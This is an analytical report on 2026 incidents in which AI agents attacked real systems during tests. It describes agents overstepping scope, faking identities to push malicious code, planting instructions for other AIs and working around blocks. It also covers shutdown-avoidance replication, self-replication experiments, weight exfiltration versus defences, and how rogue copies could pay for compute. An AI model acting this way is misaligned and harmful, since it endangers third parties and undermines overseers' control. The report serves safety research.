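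Mythos 5's decisions hardly depended on whether its surroundings looked real. When it was about to commit to publishing the package, extra evidence that the environment was real made it write that the target might be real more often, from about 11% of continuations to 88%. But it went ahead in about 45% of continuations with or without that evidence. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of continuations.

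Anthropic also tried reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped immediately 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

Permission made much more difference to Opus 4.7. It took some action against the real company in about 69% of the unaltered continuations. Adding a record showing that the company had been in business for years left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%. A notice from the company forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

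When researchers replayed the research model's run from the point where it had decided to stop, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original decision, which Anthropic had offered in July as a hopeful sign, was therefore rather lucky. In another experiment, the researchers told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty. It then quit every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. When it had the same offer but was already wondering whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns 40% of the time.

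A model that wanted to escape would have had little reason to take that offer. The early Opus 4.6 also tried to quit eight times in all, which is hard to explain if it wanted to stay on the internet. This behavior is better evidence than anything the models wrote about their aims. However, most of the replays begin from a record in which the model is already misbehaving, so it may partly be continuing a pattern.

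### What Claude believed

In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked real systems because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that those systems were part of a simulation. Anthropic based this explanation on the models' written reasoning. By September it no longer trusted that reasoning, mainly because of what it had learned about Mythos 5.

Researchers took the responses that Mythos 5 had received from outside systems and showed them, one at a time, to other copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the responses came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly said it was dealing with a real system in only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise a real system, but it rarely did so when that would have meant stopping.

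The researchers also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after deciding to publish the package, it admitted that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published, the figure was close to zero, although it had seen much more evidence that the systems were real. It was about twice as likely to admit possible harm when the researchers said its operators wouldn't read the answer (27% compared with 13%). When they asked why it was carrying on despite a risk it had just admitted, it took back the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time.

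Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It does not accuse the model of lying, and it found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. Its tools for reading a model's internal activity gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 had more doubts than it wrote down, but the output of these tools is sometimes fabricated.

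The same caution applies to the Hugging Face agents, because investigators learned the agents' motives largely from the agents' written reasoning. The agents' actions do fit that reasoning, though.

Anthropic could not find a single cause for the biased reasoning, but it regrets leaving one kind of task out of the final Mythos 5's training. These tasks were impossible by design and rewarded a model only for accepting failure. Anthropic left them out partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. It later trained another version with a broader set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, that version had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the final Mythos 5.

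Many of Anthropic's training tasks also take place in simulations, which may have taught its models to assume they are in one when they are unsure. All this makes the fault look more like a bad habit than a hidden aim. However, training can't be relied on to expose a hidden aim, because a model with one could learn to give the right answers and still keep it.

### The British tests

The models' behavior in AISI's tests from 25 to 28 July 2026 is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding about internet access, because AISI had deliberately given its agents that access. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35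 runs.

The five other models took none, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. A model that misbehaved in one run out of 20 would have a 63% chance of completing nine runs without misbehaving. The tests therefore provide a lot of evidence about Mythos 5 but very little about the other five models.

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code.

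The agent left hidden instructions where it thought other AI systems might find and follow them. One agent also posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these. AISI found no resulting harm to anyone outside.

AISI thinks the deception "emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task". None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. This is only weak evidence against a wish to escape, because they could already reach the internet without breaking out. The stronger evidence is that their efforts on the internet were aimed at solving the challenge.

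The case also makes hiding a less useful sign of scheming, because this agent was still trying to solve its task and deceived a suspicious maintainer because it had to get past him to do so. We would have learned more about its aims if it had deceived AISI about what it was doing.

In October, AISI researchers followed up on the incident using simulated copies of the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently decided, and gave invalid reasons for deciding, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers built 100 scenarios to test whether models would attack outsiders unconnected to their task. The problems were most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed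 them too.

Confusion can't fully explain the agent's behaviour. If Mythos 5 can say that people would get hurt and attack them anyway, explaining the situation more clearly will be of limited help. But this doesn't show that the agent wanted anything besides the flag.

### Meta, Google and Moonshot

Other companies had similar accidents. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that a testing error gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model exploited a weakness at another company. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had also got into real companies' systems during a test. The Indian Express puts the number at three in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Axios lists an agent from Moonshot AI among those that broke out of containment.

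These cases make it harder to attribute break-ins to one company's training. They provide little evidence about motive, because a model trying to capture a flag might well begin the same way as one trying to escape. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together escapes from containment, such as OpenAI's, with tests that someone had connected to the internet by accident or on purpose.

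### Do newer models behave better?

Anthropic built a simulated hacking test that models could solve only by going outside the permitted systems, and measured how often each model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

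This is a big improvement on Mythos 5, but the rates have not fallen steadily. Two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, did better than the newer ones, at 21% and 22%. Mythos 5 looks like an outlier. Anthropic warns that the absolute rates are probably too high, because the test software is designed to provoke bad behaviour.

The decline is clearer in ordinary programming work. Anthropic gave its models coding tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The Mythos 5 result suggests that this behaviour also occurs outside hacking tests, at least when a task is impossible by permitted means.

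By November the rates on another test were lower still. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 had used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for the new Mythos 5.2. If those figures carried over to real work, they would support the view that the incidents are a fault developers can correct.

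### When a model suspects a test

It is hard to tell whether the figures hold outside evaluations, because a system may detect that it is being evaluated, which METR (2026) calls evaluation awareness. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which it says makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

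A model that suspects it is in a test may behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it thinks nobody will get hurt. In Anthropic's simulated hacking test, every run with severe harm happened for the second reason. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as fake in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it thought the computers were real but explained away the people as bots or actors. Nothing in the test was real, so the model was right that nobody would get hurt, and its behaviour is difficult to hold against it.

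A simple calculation shows how much a low score might conceal. Let *w* be the share of scenarios in which a model suspects a test, *a* its rate of misbehaviour in those, and *b* its rate in the rest. The test measures

*m* = *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*,

but the behaviour that matters outside a test may be closer to *b*. Suppose that *w* is 96% and that the model behaves perfectly whenever it is suspicious, so that *a* is zero. An overall rate of 3.1% would then mean that *b* was about 78%. If suspicion made no difference, *b* would be 3.1%. The 96% and the 3.1% come from different tests, so this says nothing about the true rate for Mythos 5.2. But a developer can't rule out the bad case just by running more scenarios of the same kind. It needs scenarios that the model takes to be real.

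Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested. Both explanations could be true. Anthropic's tests with extra training tasks suggest that training can reduce the biased reasoning, but those tests were simulations too.

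Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation. This seems right, because in July Mythos 5 used the same excuse on the real internet. Models can't reliably tell simulations from reality, so the excuse isn't a good one.

### Laboratory evidence of scheming

A test for scheming has to determine whether a model would act against its developers if it had the chance. AISI calls this a "significantly harder scientific problem" than measuring what a model can do. In a capability test, the model is trying to demonstrate a skill, but a scheming model would have good reason to hide its aims.

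The demonstrations of strategic deception that Uuk and colleagues reviewed used rather artificial situations. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues later ran tests in a more realistic setting and found less misbehaviour. They set up four leading models as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory, checked whether the models would sabotage safety research, and confirmed no case of sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part in some of the work, but they did so openly, which is nearly the opposite of scheming.

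In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 was safe and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". METR said it would have been less confident if people hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. It did not know that an early version of the model had broken into a stranger's machine in January, because Anthropic only discovered this in August. The break-in happened in a faulty test rather than in public use, so METR's statement was still accurate, but the absence of known incidents is less reassuring when a break-in can go unnoticed for seven months.

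Mythos 5 also doesn't fit the usual picture of a schemer well. A scheming model should behave well when it suspects a test and misbehave only when it thinks the situation is real. Mythos 5 did close to the reverse. It behaved badly while insisting that it was in a test, and backed down when the researchers told it plainly that the target was real. The best evidence for scheming is that it admitted possible harm more readily when it thought its operators wouldn't see the answer. But the effect was small, and ordinary training that rewards confident answers might equally teach a model to play down problems in front of people.

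The distinction between finishing a task and having wider aims may not be stable. Anthropic recreated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, with a task that no agent could complete honestly. None of the eight standard Claude models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. Anthropic has found more generally that reward hacking learned in flawed training tasks can lead to serious misbehaviour elsewhere. A developer that keeps rewarding models for finishing by any means might therefore produce models that break rules even when doing so doesn't help them finish a task.

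The public evidence strongly favours the view that the models of 2026 broke in to finish their tasks. It is much weaker evidence that no model has other aims, because most of it comes from cases that somebody noticed.

### Losing control to a model that only wants to finish

People who see weak infrastructure as a route to loss of control can accept all this and still be worried. The International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control depends on whether anyone is in control and has a way to regain it, and doesn't mention what the system wants. Omohundro's chess-playing robot resisted being switched off even though it had no wish for freedom.

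The danger of such a motive depends on how long the task lasts. Suppose the ticket company tells its agent to keep the payment page working all summer. If an engineer shuts down a server that the page depends on, the agent has a reason to start another one somewhere else and hide it from the engineer. In a narrow sense, it would be doing its job. AISI (2026) notes that people increasingly use models for long tasks without supervision, so situations like this should become more common.

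An agent's work can also outlast the agent. At AISI, later agents could still use accounts and instructions left by an earlier run, even though no agent had tried to survive. Because of the momentum effect, an instruction to stay in bounds may become much less effective after a few more turns, so a warning at the start may not be enough to steer a long-running agent.

People who see the incidents as ordinary security failures can reply that none of these agents has yet resisted being stopped. AISI shut down all its runs within an hour of the alert. The Claude incidents ended when the agent hit a time limit, lost a connection, ran out of budget or decided to stop. An agent that tries eight times to quit is not going to resist being switched off. Agents that care only about the task also have little reason to hide from their operators, so they should be much easier to catch than a scheming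 agent. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents.

Some of these agents may stop on their own. If the research model had a 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, and each stretch was independent of the last, half of its runs would end within about 120 actions. But Anthropic is unsure whether the stretches are independent. A model that has reasoned its way into continuing once may do so every time, and so carry on indefinitely. The 5.5% also fell to zero when researchers replaced the real company's name the model had seen with a fictitious one.

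The reply is convincing about the incidents so far, but it depends on tasks being short and operators being able to end the run. Under other conditions, a task-driven agent could plausibly set up a rogue deployment and keep it going for as long as the task seemed unfinished and nobody noticed. It seems less likely that such an agent would reach the point where people are trying to regain control and can't, because it would have to treat being stopped as another obstacle to its task.

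There are some hints that Mythos 5 might keep going when told to stop. When a project's maintainer resisted its code, it considered coming back under another name. In a few replays of the PyPI run, Anthropic added the automatic check that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product, and Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a block. But an agent that works around a block to finish its task might still obey a person who told it to stop altogether.

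Developers could test this by ordering agents to stop in the middle of a simulated break-in, while leaving them an easy but forbidden way to continue. The order would have to come from someone with clear authority, and the agents would have to believe the situation was real. If they nearly always stopped, even after many hours of work on an unfinished task, there would be much less reason to fear a model aimed only at finishing the task.

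## Could a model take its own weights and run copies elsewhere?

An agent that treats being stopped as an obstacle still needs a computer to run on. Its developer can shut it down completely unless a working copy exists on someone else's machine.

Models have made working copies of themselves in experiments, but only when their weights were already public and the target machines had almost no defences. No published experiment or incident report shows a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, getting its real weights out of its developer's systems.

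### Three ways to run somewhere else

A model can most easily run copies of itself elsewhere if it is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the weights. An agent that runs on such a model doesn't need to steal the weights, because it can copy the file from its own machine or download it from a public site. To run the copy, it needs only a machine with enough memory and the right chips. Once the copy is running, nobody can switch it off remotely.

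A closed model's weights are secret, so the agent would have to steal them from the developer. The resulting copy would be just as independent, and probably more capable.

An agent can also run elsewhere without a copy of the model's weights. Much of an agent is ordinary software that sends text to a model and carries out the reply. The agent could put that software on a new machine and use someone else's paid account to keep sending requests to the developer's servers. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) mainly tested open-weight models because an agent that relies on a developer's server, and any copy of it, would stop if the developer shut that server down.

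### Palisade's experiment

The best evidence about open-weight copying comes from Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), which describes more than 1,000 runs, most of them on a small isolated network. The agent's machine held the weights of one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, and a second machine ran a web application with a deliberate security flaw. The researchers told the agent to break into the second machine, copy the model across and start it. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a request.

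In *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026), the Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT ran on their developers' servers, and their weights are not publicly available, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. Claude's 81% success rate therefore measures how well it can install another developer's model.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
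|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |

Palisade's headline figures exclude runs in which a model refused. That is reasonable for a test of capability, because a refusal doesn't show what the model could have done. But refusals would limit a chain of copies, because a copy that refused to attack the next machine would end its branch.

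The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. With refusals again excluded, Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19% on the first machine to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B, after a single prompt, spread from a machine in Canada to others in the US, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it. The demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often it would work.

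The success rate rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released the following February. The newer model was much better at moving a very large file and setting up the software to run it, and better hacking doesn't explain the rise. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it moved the weights across in only eight and got a copy working in two. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of its 36 runs, moved the weights in all 35 and got a copy working in 29. Moving large files and setting up software are ordinary engineering skills that developers want their agents to have, so these skills will probably keep improving even if nobody tries to make models better at replicating.

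The targets were so easy that the results show little about hacking ability. Each had one simple flaw and kept login details where real web applications rarely keep them. The target machines also had the expensive graphics chips needed to run the model. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding reachable machines that have such chips and are easy to break into.

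*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), published a month later, reports a similar experiment on a more varied test network, which was also isolated. The model was small enough to run on a single graphics chip. Break-in attempts often failed, but the spread continued because other copies kept trying.

In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, though nobody had suggested this. Opus 4.6 did it most often. A company that watched only for huge files leaving its network would miss this, because the weights came in from a public site that many of its engineers might use every day.

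### Why 13,000 copies is an upper bound

Palisade also built a public simulator of how fast such copies could spread. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that, starting from Opus 4.6, it produces 13,000 copies within 12 hours. The simulator uses the success rates and copying times from the experiment and assumes that the agents never run out of machines to attack.

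A simple formula gives almost the same number. Suppose that each copy attacks one machine at a time, that an attempt takes 45 minutes, and that a fraction *s* of attempts succeed. After *n* rounds of attempts, one agent has become (1 + *s*)<sup>*n*</sup> agents on average. Twelve hours is enough for 16 rounds, and with *s* at 81%,

1.81<sup>16</sup> ≈ 13,000.

The result is extremely sensitive to *s*, because every failed attempt also removes all the copies that would have followed. If better defences cut the success rate to a tenth, the same formula gives

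1.081<sup>16</sup> ≈ 3.5.

The figure of 13,000 also seems to treat every copy as being as capable as Opus 4.6, when the copies in the experiment were really Qwen3.5-122B. If one Opus agent kept attacking at its own success rate while its Qwen copies attacked at 19%, there would be only about 65 copies after 12 hours:

0.81 × (1.19<sup>16</sup> − 1) / 0.19 ≈ 65.

Even this assumes that no copy refuses, that nobody removes any copies, and that the agents know where to find suitable machines. If an agent could reach only 20 machines with the right chips, the spread would stop at 20, however good the agent was at hacking. The simulator shows how fast these models could spread if nothing slowed or stopped them. A forecast would require estimates of how many suitable machines are exposed and how quickly people would remove the copies, and Palisade measured neither. Later models might also copy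 themselves faster, which would raise the bound.

### Earlier tests

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had announced a similar result in December 2024, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. Their larger study, by Pan and colleagues, followed in March 2025. They told agents built on 32 models to replicate themselves on a second machine, with ten trials per model. They left some necessary software off the machine, so the agents had to work out what was missing. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. The best succeeded in 70% of trials, and one small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer succeeded in 30%.

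The researchers supplied the credentials for the second machine, so the agents didn't have to break into anything. Air and colleagues call this the main gap in the work. The agents only had to copy files, install software and start a program. The result is still informative, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on parts of the task and concluded that they could do little of it. Pan and colleagues argue that those tests probably understated what the models could do, since weaker models succeeded with better supporting software.

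Their claims about what models do unprompted are much weaker. In one scenario, an agent read in a file that a new version would replace it, and it copied itself to another server "without explicit instructions". But its task was to "maintain the system's persistent operation" during the upgrade, and making a copy is a fairly natural way to do that. In another scenario, which the researchers ran once, they told the agent to prevent its process from being killed, and it set the process to restart automatically.

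AISI's RepliBench, published in 2025, also covers getting money and computing power. According to Air and colleagues, it has 20 groups of tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of them. The score counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, which is a generous standard. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of 7% would be enough to score 50%, since

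1 − (1 − 0.067)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.5.

The main criticism of RepliBench is that it tests the parts separately. An agent that can do each part separately may still fail to do them in sequence. Opus 4, for example, took control of every target but rarely managed to install the model. Air and colleagues also cite a later AISI report, in which models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously.

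### Copying nobody asked for

Two reports from the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether agents would replicate themselves when their instructions didn't mention replication. In one, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an agent runs as a service on a group of machines and has to keep working properly as requests pile up. Each model had ten trials. Qwen2.5-72B started more copies of itself than the three it needed in every trial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 also started copies in every trial, but never more than they needed.

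Engineers normally handle a busy service by starting more copies of it, and the agent needed at least three copies to pass the test. So the copying is weak evidence that these models tend to spread. The surplus copies are more interesting, though they may only reflect poor judgement about how many the service needed.

The researchers then told some of the agents not to use any of the shared machines' resources. OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in 20% of these trials, down from 90% without the ban. When the researchers also threatened to shut it down if it failed, the rate rose to 30%. They attribute the increase to survival pressure, but it amounts to one more trial out of ten. Qwen3-32B is more worrying because it copied itself in 90% of trials despite the ban, with or without the threat.

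*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also describes a second version of the test, in which an automatic process repeatedly shut down parts of the agent's service. The agent could keep the service going only by setting up a separate one that the process didn't touch. Fourteen of the 21 model versions never managed this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 70% of trials with extended reasoning off and in 40% with it on. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 20% of trials, but started too many copies in 80%.

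Liu and colleagues conclude that threats to survival "fundamentally alter model behavior", citing a rise from 0% to 70% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This comparison is doubtful. The 0% matches the 2025 trials in which the model was told not to use the shared resources, while the new instructions were to take "appropriate measures" to keep the service available. Claude may simply have followed its instructions in both cases. The models in this test date from May 2025 or earlier, so their many failures offer little reassurance about current models.

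### Copies that depend on the developer

In the Shanghai tests, agents built on closed models ran without graphics chips and sent their requests to outside servers. A "replica" of Claude was therefore another copy of the agent's software, using someone else's access to those servers, while Claude's weights stayed where they were.

An agent with access to someone else's account could use everything a closed model can do without stealing its weights. Getting an account might not be very hard, because most of the secrets that AI tools found for the Nx attackers in 2025 were for AI services and cloud platforms. But the model's developer receives every request and can refuse to answer. An agent with 50 stolen keys would last longer than one with a single key, but a developer that recognised what it was doing could block it under all of them.

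Palisade's runs with Opus 4.6 show how an agent might get around this. If Anthropic had closed the account Opus was using, Opus would have stopped, but the Qwen copies it had installed would have kept running. Cotra had this kind of helper in mind, but in Palisade's experiment Qwen3.5-122B was much less capable than Opus, succeeding about a quarter as often.

### What protects a frontier model's weights

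The first barrier is the set of access rules that determine which jobs and credentials can read the weights. These rules matter most for agents that do research inside an AI developer. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the weights of the models involved to restricted storage.

The second barrier is the size of the file. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, roughly one for every billion parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Liu and colleagues list an open-weight model from Moonshot AI with 1,000 billion parameters. At the same rate, its file would be close to 1,000 gigabytes. Many developers of closed models don't publish the size of their models.

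Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, calculate how much a limit on outgoing data would slow a theft. The number of days a theft takes, *T*, is the size of the file divided by the amount the thief can get out each day. If defenders have the same chance *p* of noticing on any day, the chance that they miss the whole theft is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>.

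A thief who can shrink the weights file finishes sooner and gives the defenders fewer days to notice. Brown and colleagues estimate that a thief could make the file 16 to 100 times smaller, which would cut the time needed to steal it from months to days.

The 16-fold figure comes from a test on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, which lost little accuracy. The higher figures come from measuring how closely the weights of larger models could be reconstructed, not from testing a large model after the whole process. The calculation also assumes a human thief who has already broken in and can read the weights, so it covers only the last part of a theft.

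The compressed weights need further training before they work properly, which took a billion tokens of text even for the small model. A human thief could do this training after stealing the weights, but an escaping model would need another agent, already running outside with its own computing power, to do it.

Developers can also check whether a model's responses are carrying hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a check that holds leakage to 0.5% or less. If that means a thief could use only 1/200 of the capacity otherwise available, a theft would take at least 200 times as long, which would more than cancel out the gain from compression. This comparison with compression is rough because the two papers start from different assumptions. The 2025 paper also warns that the check can't protect weights by itself. *Anytime-valid detection of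 LLM weight exfiltration* (October 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a newer version. Because a server has to send out responses, checking them can reduce leakage but never eliminate it, and small secrets such as passwords could still get out.

These checks cover only the responses a model sends to its users, but the July agents got out through a package server. A limit on outgoing data is a strong barrier to theft only if it applies to every connection from the machines that hold the weights, including those that staff use for research.

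Brown and colleagues favour a cheaper defence, a hidden mark in the weights that lets the developer recognise a stolen copy. This might deter a rival company from using the copy openly. It would do much less against a rogue model, because the developer would have to find the copy before checking it for the mark, and finding it wouldn't bring it back under control.

Hardware is the last barrier. Palisade ran Qwen3.5-122B on two graphics chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Holding a file of 1,000 gigabytes would take at least 13 such chips working together, and the copy would have to pay for them or take them from someone. Responding to Palisade's experiment in May, Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that self-replication by something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos was "not currently feasible, due to the intense resource requirements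 involved". Air and colleagues expect the barrier to weaken as smaller models become more capable, and the smallest model that succeeded in their tests already ran on one chip.

It is less clear whether a closed model would try to take its weights. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to take its weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. This controlled test gave the model a particular reason to leave, so it is weak evidence of how often a model would try in ordinary work, and even weaker evidence of whether an attempt would succeed against real defences. A developer could test this more directly by putting a worthless file the size of the model's weights where the weights are normally kept, and asking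 its best agents to get it out.

Developers have given replication a smaller role in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy once treated the ability to replicate autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, the company reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays a release. Both companies have other reasons to protect their weights, including the risk of theft by rivals and governments, so these changes don't mean that either guards them less carefully. But even if a model became much better at copying itself, that alone would no longer require either company to strengthen its safeguards.

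## Could a model outside its developer's control pay for computing and stay running?

A copied model stops working when its machine is switched off, and machines with the right chips cost money every hour. A model outside its developer's control would need an income, or hardware that someone else was paying for. No public incident so far shows a model earning money and spending it to keep itself running. But agents have looked for money, and they have used other people's accounts and machines for days at a time. Some of the access they gained remained usable by later agents.

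### The rogue replication argument

METR set out the main premises in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), which tested agents for what it called autonomous replication and adaptation. The requirements include making money, "for example through freelance work or cybercrime", and turning money or other resources into more computing power. METR did not require a model to be able to steal its own weights, because somebody else might leak or steal them, and might also retrain the model to be better at supporting itself. METR warns that putting a limit on the risks from a system would be much harder if it could multiply outside human control. Even crude attacks could do serious harm if enough copies carried them out.

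METR's 2024 rogue replication threat model treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat, according to Air and colleagues. Grey and Segerie, who also draw on METR's 2024 work, include in their description the ability to maintain copies on new machines and adapt to new security measures. They argue that if a model could do all this reliably, its developer could not stop it by shutting down servers or monitoring requests. Copies that earned more or hid better would outlast the rest, so the population would become harder to remove even if no copy planned it.

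This conclusion depends on how fast people remove the copies as well as on what the copies can do. Suppose that each copy earns *r* dollars a day and costs *c* dollars a day to run, that people shut down a fraction *d* of the copies each day, and that setting up a replacement costs *k* dollars. The population can keep its size only if

*r* − *c* ≥ *dk*.

If people removed 5% of the copies a day and each replacement cost $1,000, every copy would have to earn $50 a day more than it cost to run. Faster removal raises *d*, and stricter identity checks on people who rent computers raise *k*. Only the running cost is easy to estimate. The other three quantities are guesses, because no model is known to have operated this way.

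### Whether a model could earn enough

Air and colleagues estimate that hardware costs about $1 to $8 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $70,000 a year. A model that could do a skilled freelancer's job might well earn that much. But their experiment used fairly small open-weight models that needed only one or two chips. If $8 an hour is the price of a two-chip machine, the 13 chips needed for a 1,000-gigabyte model would cost about $450,000 a year. One set of chips can run many agents at once, which would help cover the cost, but only if there were enough paid work for all of them.

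Crime may be less profitable than the argument assumes. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of online cybercrime communities, found almost no discussion of using coding assistants or agents to expand most existing kinds of crime, such as ransomware. People used generative AI to make bots and romance scams harder to detect, but these activities were becoming saturated. Profit per unit had fallen sharply, partly because fewer potential victims were left, so people had to operate on a larger scale.

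That is a problem for any plan that relies on more copies always bringing in more money. If a fraud can yield at most *M* dollars a year, it can support no more than *M*/*c* copies, where *c* is now the yearly cost of one copy. At the prices above, a fraud worth $10 million a year could support between about 140 and 1,100 copies, however quickly the model copied itself. The model would also have to compete with human criminals who can use similar models and already have bank accounts. However, the study appeared in March 2026, before the July incidents showed how well large groups of agents could break into companies. Its evidence is also about what people were doing with AI, and a model working for itself might find other sources of income.

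Sceptics also reply that it is easier to stop a rogue model from spending money than from getting it. Sellers of large amounts of computing power can ask who their customers are and cut off suspicious ones. Defenders of the argument answer that a small group of copies wouldn't need to place large orders and would need only a few sellers who didn't ask many questions. Both sides could be right, because a rogue model might find enough hardware to survive but still have far less than any major AI company.

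If an agent could earn more than it cost to run, people would have a strong reason to run one for profit before any model started such a business alone. A human owner could supply the identity documents and bank account that a model lacks. At first this would be an ordinary business or crime, and it would become a loss of control only if the owner could no longer direct the agent or switch it off.

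### What agents have tried to get

During its hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address to register on PyPI, and registering the address required a phone number. Anthropic reports that the model tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. Both attempts failed. It then found a free, disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked, so it no longer needed the money.

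The model was evidently willing to take other people's money for its task, but it could not get enough to buy a phone number. It stopped trying to get money once a free option was sufficient. Wiblin, discussing METR's 2026 work, describes a similar case in which Claude Opus 4.6 found that an account was out of credits and used a free model from the internet instead. Free services may be enough to finish a task, but they are unlikely to keep a large model running for months.

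The most direct attempt to turn computing power into money happened during the training of ROME, an agent model built at Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduces ROME, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing calculations, and some was probing the company's internal network.

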